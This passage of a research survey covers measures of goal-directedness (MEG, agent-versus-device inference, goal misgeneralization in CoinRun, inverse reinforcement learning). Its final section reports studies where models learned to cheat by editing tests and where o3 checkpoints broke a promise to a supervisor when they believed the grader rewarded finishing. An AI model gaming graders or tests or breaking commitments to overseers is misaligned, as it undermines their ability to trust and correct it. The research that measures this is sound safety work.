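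Next, the observer works out what a mouse with this utility would do. Assuming perfect play would exclude every clumsy mouse, so MacDermott and colleagues allow for all levels of competence. In the grid, a policy can earn any average utility from −1 to +1. For each average, they take the policy that earns it and is otherwise as random as possible, which means that it has the highest entropy. This assumes nothing about the mouse except its utility and how well it does. For a single decision, these policies all have the exponential form that Rawat and Rust describe, with β in place of 1/σ:

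π_β(d | s) = exp(β U(s, d)) / Σ_d′ exp(β U(s, d′)),

where U(s, d) is the expected utility of step *d* when the cheese is on side *s*. The number β is the mouse's competence. At β = 0 the mouse flips a coin, at high values it nearly always takes the better step, and at negative values it favors the worse one.

Finally, the observer compares these predictions with the mouse's actual policy π. If *n* actions are available,

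MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ log π_β(D | S) − log(1/n) ].

The first term is the log-probability that the model assigns to what the mouse does, and the second is the log-probability of the same action under a random guess. When a system makes several decisions, the gains from each are added together.

For the mouse that steps toward the cheese 80% of the time, the model fits exactly at β = log 2, where the predicted probability of that step is 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log-probability of the model's predictions is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for a coin flip. The mouse's MEG for cheese is the difference, 0.19. If a mouse always steps toward the cheese, the model predicts it perfectly in the limit of high β, so the mouse scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two actions.

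MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. On average, each step of the 80% mouse multiplies the odds by e^0.19, or about 1.2. A single step is weak evidence, but over 100 steps the odds of cheese-seeking over coin-flipping would typically grow by a factor of more than 200 million.

### The curtain mouse again

The cheese is equally likely to be in any of three places. The curtain mouse takes it in two of them and leaves it in the third, behind the curtain. Its policy is deterministic, but its score for cheese is low. A utility that depends only on cheese doesn't distinguish between the three places, so the model mouse must take the cheese with the same probability in each. The best fit is 2/3, the rate at which the real mouse takes it. The average log-probability is then (2/3) log(2/3) + (1/3) log(1/3) = −0.64, and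 MEG is about 0.06.

For the utility "cheese unless curtained", the mouse always acts optimally, so its MEG is 0.69. An observer who goes by the higher score will conclude that the mouse dislikes curtained cheese, not that it likes cheese and makes mistakes at curtains. This conclusion follows from MEG's model of error, in which mistakes are random slips that depend only on how much utility is at stake. For a mouse that wants cheese, the same amount is at stake in all three places. If the model allowed for mice that make mistakes specifically at curtains, "cheese" would fit perfectly too.

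The choice of variables matters just as much. When an observer has no particular utility in mind, MacDermott and colleagues let them choose target variables, then take the highest MEG over all utilities that depend on those variables. If the only target is whether the mouse ends up with cheese, there are three utilities to consider, because rescaling makes no difference: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese, and being indifferent. The curtain mouse then scores 0.06. If the targets also include whether there was a curtain, it scores 0.69. The mouse makes the same moves in both cases, but including the curtain makes it look far more goal-directed.

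### What MacDermott and colleagues proved

Multiplying the utility by any nonzero number or adding a constant to it does not change MEG. Older methods from inverse reinforcement learning lack this property when an observer plugs in a utility. For example, with β fixed at 1, doubling the utility assigned to a mouse that always goes to the cheese raises the log-probability of its behavior from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the mouse behaves the same way. In MEG, the best β halves when the utility doubles, so the score does not change.

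The minimum score is 0. A completely random policy gets this score, and so does any system when it is scored on something it cannot affect. The score cannot exceed the sum of log *n* over all decisions, and a policy reaches that maximum if it is the only optimal one for the utility.

Suppose a system can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's. A further theorem shows that its MEG for tomorrow's outcome, over all utilities, is at least as high as its MEG for next week's. An observer therefore doesn't have to wait a week to find evidence of a long-term goal. But the theorem also means that a high MEG for tomorrow's outcome doesn't show whether the system wants that outcome for its own sake or as a means to next week's.

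### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without entering the cliff squares along the top row. Wind blows it one extra square upward 30% of the time. The agent's reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

In one experiment, "Measuring Goal-Directedness" extends the goal region from one square to four and scores the optimal policy for each version. It computes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for the actual reward and also searches for the utility function over states with the highest MEG, using a small neural network to represent the candidates.

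| Squares in goal region | MEG for the actual reward | Highest MEG found, any utility over states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal region is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The score for the actual reward therefore falls as the region grows, though not at every step. The other score stays high because the optimal agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks like an agent that wants only those. The agent therefore scores higher for a narrower goal than for the larger one it was optimal for. In the first row, the search found a lower score than the actual reward's, which can happen because the search guarantees only a lower bound.

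The other experiment used agents that took a random action some fraction ε of the time. MEG for the actual reward was 2.4 at ε = 0.1, 0.20 at ε = 0.5 and 0.008 at ε = 0.9. The highest MEG found for any utility over states fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to 0.09.

The agent that acts optimally most of the time probably scores only 2.4 because MEG's model of error makes mistakes rarer the more utility they lose, whereas these agents walk off a cliff as readily as they take a harmless detour. The mouse example shows the same effect. Suppose the mouse is equally likely to find a whole cheese or a crumb worth a tenth as much, and steps toward whichever it finds 80% of the time. The best-fitting β is now a compromise between the two cases, and MEG drops from 0.19 to about 0.12. A model in which the mouse errs at a constant rate would still give 0.19.

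### Signs, actions and distributions

Multiplying the utility by −1 doesn't change MEG, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 for wanting it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that the score measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident, and that reliable failure isn't an accident either. They also offer a signed version, which gives a negative score to a policy that does worse than random. This version rules out the mouse that hates cheese and plans backwards, but only by assuming that doing better than chance at something counts as pursuing it.

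The measure must also exclude trivial goals. The reward function in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair rewards whatever the policy does, so any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for it. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the system's actions out of the target variables and considering only the actions' effects. This is easy for a mouse, but a language model's actions are its text, and MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring its goal-directedness toward its own text would not be very insightful. Someone has to decide which effects of the text to measure, and if they leave out the one the model is steering toward, the score may be misleadingly low.

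Finally, MEG depends on how often each situation comes up, even when behavior in each situation stays the same. If one piece of cheese in a hundred is behind a curtain, the curtain mouse scores 0.64 for cheese. If half are, it scores 0. If nine in ten are, it scores 0.37, but the best-fitting model is a mouse that avoids cheese. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores, for example because a different first move leads them to spend their time in different parts of the environment.

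None of this makes MEG depend on mechanism, but "the policy's MEG for cheese" is incomplete until someone says in which environment.

### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal with random behavior, which is a weak competitor. A stone that always falls is far from random, but physics predicts its path better than a desire to reach the ground does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare goals with mechanical rules instead. They define a device as a system that an observer describes directly by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent as one that an observer describes by what it optimizes. Starting from even odds, they use Bayes' theorem to compute the probability that an observed system is an agent:

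P(agent | behavior) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where each M is the average probability of the behavior over all the agents or devices under consideration.

In their experiments, an object moved around a grid containing walls and four colored balloons. Each possible agent wanted one balloon and made mistakes at some unknown rate. Each possible device chose its next move based on the kind of cell in front of it and its last move. With 24 such combinations and four possible moves, there are 4²⁴, or about 10¹⁴, deterministic devices.

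When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypothesis scored about 19 units of log-probability higher than the agent hypothesis. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypothesis scored about 7 units higher, which is odds of roughly 900 to 1. The agent hypothesis also scored higher when the object took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because no simple rule would have got it there. After 100 random moves, neither hypothesis explained the behavior well, and the probability that the object was a device was 92%.

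Two of the results depended heavily on which hypotheses Orseau and colleagues had included. Their method classified an object that turned whenever it met a wall as a device. One might say that the object wanted to avoid walls, but that was not among the four goals. Another object headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. An agent with a fixed goal explained this worse than a device did (92 against 64 units of log-probability lost), but an agent that could switch goals explained it much better (30).

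Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective because it reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases. The calculation uses only behavior, although the word "device" may suggest a claim about mechanism. Their example is the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network reacts to each position without searching ahead, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

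### Counting reward functions

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, consider how easily a policy could arise by optimizing something. Suppose we draw a reward function at random and take a policy that is optimal for it, or nearly so. They define the goal-directedness of a policy π₀ as

G(π₀) = P(π₀ | random reward, then optimize) / P(π₀ | random policy).

A policy that is optimal for many reward functions scores above 1. Computing the ratio directly is impractical, so they train a classifier to guess which of the two procedures produced a given policy and convert the classifier's probability *q* into q/(1 − q). They also use a version with sparse reward functions, which give a reward in only a few places, arguing that these are simpler and require more foresight.

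The mouse example again shows how the choice of variables affects the score. If we draw a separate random reward for each step in each situation, each of the mouse's four deterministic policies is optimal a quarter of the time, so all four score 1. If the reward depends only on whether the mouse gets cheese, Toward is optimal for half of the draws and Away for the other half, so Toward and Away score 2 and the constant policies score 0.

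Xu and Rivera tested the idea on 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions. The most informative feature was whether a policy took actions that left it in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed took fewer such actions and kept more states within reach. For language models, their approximation relies on classifiers that take internal activations as input, so it is no longer purely behavioral.

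Unlike MEG, this ratio doesn't specify a goal. A high value can support the claim "S has goals" but not "S wants X". The mouse's ratio, for example, is the same whether the mouse seeks cheese or avoids it.

### Allowing for what a system can do

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may try as hard as it can and still miss the cheese one time in five. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how much of its ability a system applies to a given task. Let R be the system's average return, R₀ the return of random actions, and R_c the best return that any policy with the system's capabilities could get. Then

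GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time earns 0.6, and a mouse that moves at random earns 0. If the first mouse could find the cheese every time, R_c is 1 and GD is 0.6. If its nose is right only 80% of the time, R_c is 0.6 and GD is 1, because the mouse is doing as well as it can. A score above 1 would mean that the observer had underestimated the mouse's capabilities.

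| Policy | Average reward | MEG for cheese | GD, if the mouse could always find the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Toward 80% of the time | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Always left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Away | −1 | 0.69 | −1 |

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had an error of about 10%. To find out what the models could do, Everitt and colleagues separately asked them to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers that a model would build if it always estimated heights that well.

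Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. Most models were not fully goal-directed, and the ranking of the models was similar across four tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but did not bring it up to its estimated ability.

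These results assume that a short task shows what a model can do, because it takes less motivation than a long one. The test also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that training may have taught the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with careful measurement. A low score could therefore mean that a model is pursuing another goal well.

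Everitt and colleagues account for a model's capability by inferring it from the model's answers to other prompts, without looking inside the system. Those answers are part of the same input-output function, so two systems with identical input-output behavior get the same score, provided the task is split into subtasks the same way for both.

### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, partly by pointing to awkward cases for MEG. Suppose a mouse is looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. Nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese, so its MEG for cheese is 0 however hard it searches. A stone also scores 0, and so does a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard add that 0 is also the highest possible score in a grid without cheese, so all behaviors there are equally goal-directed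 toward cheese.

A score of 0 is reasonable if MEG measures evidence, since an empty grid provides no evidence about cheese. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goals. But the objection succeeds against anyone who takes a low score to show that a system has no goal. Rajcic and Søgaard think the capability-conditioned measure could handle such cases, but for the stone, the best achievable return equals the random one, so GD becomes 0/0.

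They also object that goals come at different levels of detail. If every cheese in the grid is cheddar, then "cheese" and "cheddar" give every outcome the same utility, and no score can separate them. An observer can add mozzarella to the grid, but then has to ask whether the mouse wants a particular brand. Each question can be answered by adding another variable, but the list of variables is never complete.

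Other agents cause a different problem. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice in a grid, where each can smell the cheese and see what the other decides. Each decision then depends on the other, which an ordinary causal model does not allow. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, the second has to judge whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game-theoretic models can represent this, but they require assumptions about whether the mice cooperate, and the computation grows exponentially. An observer could instead hold the first mouse's policy fixed and treat that mouse as part of the second's environment. This gives a definite score, but the score may change whenever the first mouse's policy does.

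Rajcic and Søgaard's most general objection concerns Dennett's view, which MEG is meant to formalize. They argue that if several interpretations can be equally good, a measure based on that view cannot be tracking a property of the system. They recommend watching how AI agents behave in realistic simulations with other agents, though they concede that changes in how people use AI may make such simulations out of date.

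In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) accept the premise and draw a milder conclusion. They argue that whether a system is an agent always depends on a reference frame: where the system's boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in its behavior count as adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of 20 degrees if we let any goal count. On this view, the remedy is to state the frame. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a similar reply for MEG-style measures, which it says make the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. McGregor and colleagues even consider it a strength of their framework that several attributions can fit one system, because they regard both taking the intentional stance and applying it in a particular way as choices.

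*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) rejects frame-dependence because it would make agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. This seems too quick, since speed also depends on a frame of reference, and physicists still measure it objectively once they have chosen one. But physics also has rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. No such rule converts the curtain mouse's score of 0.06 in one frame into its 0.69 in another, and Abel and colleagues leave open both how to define a frame mathematically and how to choose one. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a score is objective within a frame, but it doesn't show that the choice of frame is harmless.

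*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) responds to the limits of behavioral measures by judging a system's actions against how the system itself represents its surroundings. In the experiments, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, moved through grids to a goal square. Its behavior alone was informative. When a grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key, though the prompt gave it no reason to collect it.

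Arghal and colleagues then decoded a map of the grid from the model's internal activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. They take this to mean that many of the failures came from a blurred picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. The evidence is mixed, because the model's moves overall fitted the real grid better (about 87% optimal) than the decoded map (82.5%). They suggest this may be because they reduced blurry locations to single squares. Their approach also goes beyond the input-output function, since it relies on the model's internal activations.

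Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful heuristics if people state the measures' assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. This leaves little disagreement about practice, because MacDermott and colleagues already present their scores as relative to a choice of variables and an environment.

### What a proof about MEG would establish

A proof that a system's MEG for X is at least *c* in environment E shows that, at some level of competence, the hypothesis that the system pursues X predicts its actions in E better than chance by at least *c*. This is a mathematical fact about the policy and the environment, so it holds for every behavioral twin. Of the four policies for the deterministic mouse in the grid, only Toward has a signed MEG for cheese of at least 0.5. Unsigned MEG is at least 0.5 for Toward and Away.

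The proof would not show that X is the system's only goal or its best-fitting one. With a threshold of 0.05, the curtain mouse passes for both "cheese" and "cheese unless curtained". Four choices also stay outside the proof:

- **The environment.** It determines which situations count and how often each comes up. The curtain mouse's score for cheese can be anything from 0 to nearly 0.69.
- **The variables.** They determine which goals are candidates at all.
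- **The model of error.** It determines which departures from the best action an observer should expect from a system that wants X.
- **The threshold.** At c = 0.1, the 80% mouse wants cheese and the curtain mouse doesn't. A fixed threshold also means less as decisions accumulate, because a mouse that repeats its 80% choice a hundred times scores 19.

Proving that a system does not pursue X is harder than proving that it does. One value of β that predicts well is enough to establish a lower bound on MEG, but the upper bound needed to prove the negative has to cover every β. That is manageable for a single known utility, because MacDermott and colleagues show that prediction quality is a concave function of β, so any peak is the highest one. But a developer who says that a model has no dangerous goals is usually talking about a whole class of utilities. MacDermott and colleagues' search through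 such a class can stop at a peak that isn't the highest, so finding only low scores doesn't rule out a high-scoring utility in the class.

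## Telling goals apart by changing the situation

Adding mozzarella to a grid where the only cheese is cheddar can show whether a mouse wants cheddar in particular or any cheese. An observer can tell two goals apart this way whenever they lead to the same behavior in the situations seen so far but to different behavior in another situation the observer can arrange.

### Devaluation

Psychologists use this method to find out whether an animal is pursuing an outcome or repeating a habit. In a devaluation test, they make an outcome unrewarding and see whether the animal keeps doing what it did to get it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* gives the example of a rat that has learned where to find water in a maze. If the experimenter moves the water and the rat stops going to the old location after very little training, psychologists take this as evidence that it represents the water as a goal.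 The amount of training matters because even a habit fades after enough unrewarded trips.

Suppose we train two mice to press a lever for cheese. We then let both eat cheese that makes them ill, away from the lever. When we put them back, we disconnect the lever so they can't learn anything new by pressing it. The mouse that presses out of habit continues, because nothing bad has happened after a press, while the mouse that was pressing to get cheese stops. We would also need a second lever that delivers something else, to check whether the mouse that stopped is too sick to press anything.

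The two mice behaved alike on every ordinary day of training, but their input-output functions differ because the bad cheese is part of their input history. The test therefore uses only behavior.

### Moving the coin

The best-known test of this kind in AI uses CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play it from screen pixels. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" required the same moves.

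Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents made this mistake much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that agents trained with coins spread evenly over only the rightmost 20% of the level collected coins anywhere in it.

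In another game used by Langosco and colleagues, the agent was a mouse in a maze, and the reward was a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the mouse went to the corner anyway. In a variant, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Nothing in training had required it to favor color or shape, but it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow the color more than the shape.

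Besides "get the coin" and "go right", the agents' goal could have been to reach a tall wall facing left, since the coin was always next to one. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments, which favored "go right". They also calculated how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if it couldn't see it. Even the agents that had only ever found coins at the far end hit the coin more often than that, so they may not have been completely indifferent to it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a slight overperformance of 3.63% by a standard agent, but points out that the agent may simply have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. It also reports that an agent that kept learning in levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward there, generalized correctly.

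Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should test today's language-model agents in the same way, by systematically changing the environment instead of comparing scores. They cite a study of walking robots in which a simple controller that ignores its sensors performed about as well as networks trained by reinforcement learning. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the networks got much worse, but the simple controller kept working. Drawing on the history of animal research, Cherep and colleagues also warn that failing to detect an ability doesn't show that it is absent.

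### Which ambiguities more environments remove

CoinRun's designers knew the reward and wanted to know what the agent had learned. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer has to infer the reward from the agent's behavior. According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), most work in the field had used data from a single fixed environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) instead lets the observer choose a series of environments and watch the same agent in each.

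They start from a theorem by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Suppose the agent collects a reward R(s) each time it arrives in state *s*, and future rewards count for less by a factor γ per step. A policy π is optimal for R if and only if, for every action *a*,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P_π contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, and P_a contains the corresponding probabilities for an agent that takes action *a*. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward that the policy will collect starting from each state. So the condition is that following the policy is never worse than taking another action once and then returning to the policy. Each environment gives a list of such inequalities, and the observer keeps the reward functions that satisfy all of them.

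Some ambiguity always remains, because multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to the reward for every state, leaves the agent's best policy unchanged in every environment. Amin and Singh regard this as a choice of units, like dollars or cents, and rescale every reward function to run from 0 to 1. A reward of zero everywhere also fits any behavior.

Other ambiguity comes from observing an agent in too few environments. In Amin and Singh's example, the agent is in a maze and always takes the shortest path to a place *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also like a place *y* that lies on one of the shortest paths. Moving the walls shows that it does like *y*. In another maze, where *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four steps away, the agent goes to *y*, which shows roughly how much it values *y* compared with *x*.

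If the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, a short procedure recovers the whole reward function. For a mouse, it works like this:

1. Pair up the places and let the mouse choose, in each pair, between staying where it is and moving to the other. Drop the losers and repeat until only the mouse's favorite place is left. Find its least favorite in the same way.
2. In each remaining place, let the mouse choose between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst place with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α after each answer.

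Suppose staying in a corner with brie is worth 0.3 to the mouse. It chooses a gamble worth 0.5 over the corner, the corner over a gamble worth 0.25, and a gamble worth 0.375 over the corner. These three choices show that the corner's value is between 0.25 and 0.375. One environment can offer such a choice for every place at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of places divided by the permitted error. For 100 places and an error of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough.

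Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 each, and the rest were worth nothing. They tried to infer these values from each of 100 mazes alone, using a range of settings for the inference method. Even the best combination of maze and settings misjudged at least one square's value by more than 5.

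This procedure assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment and wants the same things in all of them. If a mouse always chose the option it liked less, the procedure would still produce an answer, but it would infer the reverse of the mouse's preferences. Testing in more environments wouldn't reveal the error, nor would it rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs, which fit an agent's policy even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

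| Source of ambiguity | Example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Cheese is worth 1 or 10, with everything else scaled to match | Nothing, but no optimal behavior depends on it |
| Too few environments | The mouse may also like a place on the way to the cheese | Mazes where the two reward functions favor different routes |
| Unexplained errors | The mouse errs at curtains, or it dislikes cheese behind them | An assumption about which errors to expect |

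### Wanting the coin and missing it

Moving the coin in CoinRun rules out an agent that wants the coin and is good at getting it wherever it is. It does not rule out one that wants the coin and looks for it in the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues themselves mention that an agent trained to pursue a coin in a fixed position might not recognize it elsewhere. There are then two accounts of the same run to the right:

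- The agent wants to reach the right end and navigates well.
- The agent wants the coin but navigates badly, because it always heads for the place where coins used to be.

Both accounts also fit the training levels. We could remove the coin, but an agent that expects to find coins at the right end would still go there. We could start the agent at the right end with the coin to its left, but an agent that looks for coins only at the right end would stay where it was. If the agent did go left, we could still say that it wanted to reach the right end and got lost. Whatever the agent does, we can keep the goal we attributed to it by changing our account of its mistakes.

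Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization avoids this by including a model of how an agent with a given goal behaves. Following Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices, it says that a policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new environment but the agent hypothesis predicts its behavior better than the device hypothesis does. One popular model of an agent makes the probability of a path proportional to exp(R), where R is the total reward along it. With a reward of 10 for the coin, any particular path that collects the coin is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as any particular path that misses it. Under this model, an agent that keeps running past the coin is very unlikely to want it. But a model that allowed for agents that fail to recognize a moved coin would make the same behavior quite likely even if the agent wants the coin.

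Researchers can at least check for general incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this in a maze game where a mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Only the chests give reward. The mouse can reach at most three chests in the test levels, so if it is carrying more than three keys, it has probably put too much weight on collecting them. Mice with low scores could still find their way around, judging by their number of keys. They probably hadn't just become bad at mazes, but they might have made a more specific mistake, such as expecting more chests.

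As with the curtain mouse, choosing between the two accounts requires a standard of rationality. Most people would say that the agent wants to go right, because then we don't have to assume that the agent makes a special kind of mistake.

### Predicting behavior in an untried environment

Even if we assume that a system maximizes expected utility, and we know its utility function, we may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment because we don't know what it believes about that environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can predict.

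They make four assumptions. The system's behavior fits some world model, meaning a set of equations for how each variable depends on others. The system chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to that model. The system is "grounded", meaning the model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment. Finally, the observer can see the utility that results from each decision. The observer doesn't know which world model the system has, only that it must fit the training data.

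An observer can rule out a decision in the new environment if some alternative has higher expected utility under every world model that fits. Consider a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and wants patients to recover. In the new environment, patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level *z*. Bellot and colleagues' general condition allows for other information about the patient, but without any, it simplifies. The observer can rule out treatment 0 exactly when

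P₁(z, recovery) + P₀(z, no recovery) > 1,

where P₁(z, recovery) is the proportion of all patients in training who had blood pressure *z* and recovered when given treatment 1, and P₀ is the same for treatment 0.

In their example, 40% of patients in training had blood pressure *z*. All of these recovered on treatment 1, and half on treatment 0. The other 60% had a different blood pressure, so nobody has seen how they would respond once the drug changed it. In the worst case for treatment 1, none of them would recover on it and all of them would recover on treatment 0, so treatment 1 would help 40% of all patients and treatment 0 would help 20% + 60% = 80%, a difference of −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, it would help 20% and treatment 1 would help everyone, a difference of −0.8. Since either treatment could be worse, the observer can't rule out either.

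Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with two world models that predict exactly the same results in training but differ when blood pressure is fixed at *z*. One then predicts that treatment 1 will help 80% of patients and treatment 0 will help 20%. The other predicts 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. Two AIs with these models would want the same thing, reason equally well and behave identically in training, but they would choose different treatments for the new patients.

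The observer could make the prediction if the new situation had been more common in training. With the same recovery rates, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if blood pressure *z* had occurred in more than two thirds of patients. Seeing the AI in several environments also narrows the range. But if the observer and the AI know only that something about patients' blood pressure will change, no amount of training data would let the observer rule out any decision.

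Weaker assumptions widen the range of possible differences between the treatments:

| What the observer assumes | Worst case for treatment 1 | Worst case for treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI predicts training outcomes exactly and wants recovery | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its predictions may be slightly off (by up to 0.1 in total variation distance) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It wants something else, which it gets in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
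| It wants something with no known link to recovery | −1 | −1 |

The last row is the worst possible result, meaning the observer has learned nothing. So to predict anything, the observer needs some information about how the AI's actual goal relates to the utility they can see. Bellot and colleagues also allow for imperfect rationality by supposing that the AI can miss an advantage smaller than some amount λ. The observer must then show that one decision beats another by more than λ. This covers an AI that overlooks small differences but not one that runs past the only thing it wants.

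The two medical AIs have different input-output functions because they treat the new patients differently. An observer with the complete functions could look up what each AI does. Bellot and colleagues' bounds apply to observers who have seen only part of those functions.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

During training, an automated grader scores many of a language model's answers. A model that wants to do what its developers intend and a model that wants a good score behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. As in CoinRun, the observer has to separate the two goals, but there is no easy equivalent of moving the coin. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead change what the model believes the grader rewards, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive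 Belief Updates*.

The researchers trained models further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as if certain facts were true. They chose this over describing the grader's preferences in the prompt because a model might not believe the description, or might recognize a test and choose the answer it thinks the testers want. They used about 4,600 documents for each set of facts. The documents described what people or graders prefer but never how an AI model behaves, so that the model couldn't simply copy the behavior.

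They trained two copies of each model. One copy read that the grader prefers a certain style of Python code and that users prefer the opposite style, and the other copy read the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader prefers it) − (rate of the style when users prefer it).

The documents have to say that the grader's preferences conflict with someone else's, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may conclude that users like it too and change its style to please them. In other versions, the grader's preferences conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership or with an invented European law.

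To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other kinds of task, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this mainly to weak training, since the original model already favored the grader. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. Its average grader gap for one style feature was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

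The main experiment used checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from before any safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it can't finish its work without it. One copy of each checkpoint had read that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had read the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
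|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it had read about the grader. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average grader gap for style also grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed little. This is good evidence that the later model was more inclined to do what it believed the grader would reward, but it doesn't show that the model wanted reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself.

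The test resembles devaluation in that it changes what an action is supposed to bring and checks whether the behavior changes. But the mouse learns about the bad cheese by eating it, which is part of its ordinary input history, whereas the language model learns about the grader because someone changes its weights. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that this produces a new model, while their conclusions are about the original one. They therefore have to assume that the extra training changes only the intended beliefs. It may have changed more than that, since both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promises much less often than the checkpoint itself had. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general.

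Two systems with the same input-output function can respond differently to the same training, which matters for the reduction test. For example, suppose two tiny networks each multiply their input by two weights, *a* and *b*. One has a = b = 1, and the other has a = 10 and b = 0.1. Both multiply the input by 1, so they behave identically. Each is then trained for one step to output 2 when the input is 1, using gradient descent on half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.01. The first network's weights become 1.01 and 1.01, so it outputs about 1.02. The second network's become 10.001 and 0.2, so it outputs about 2.00.

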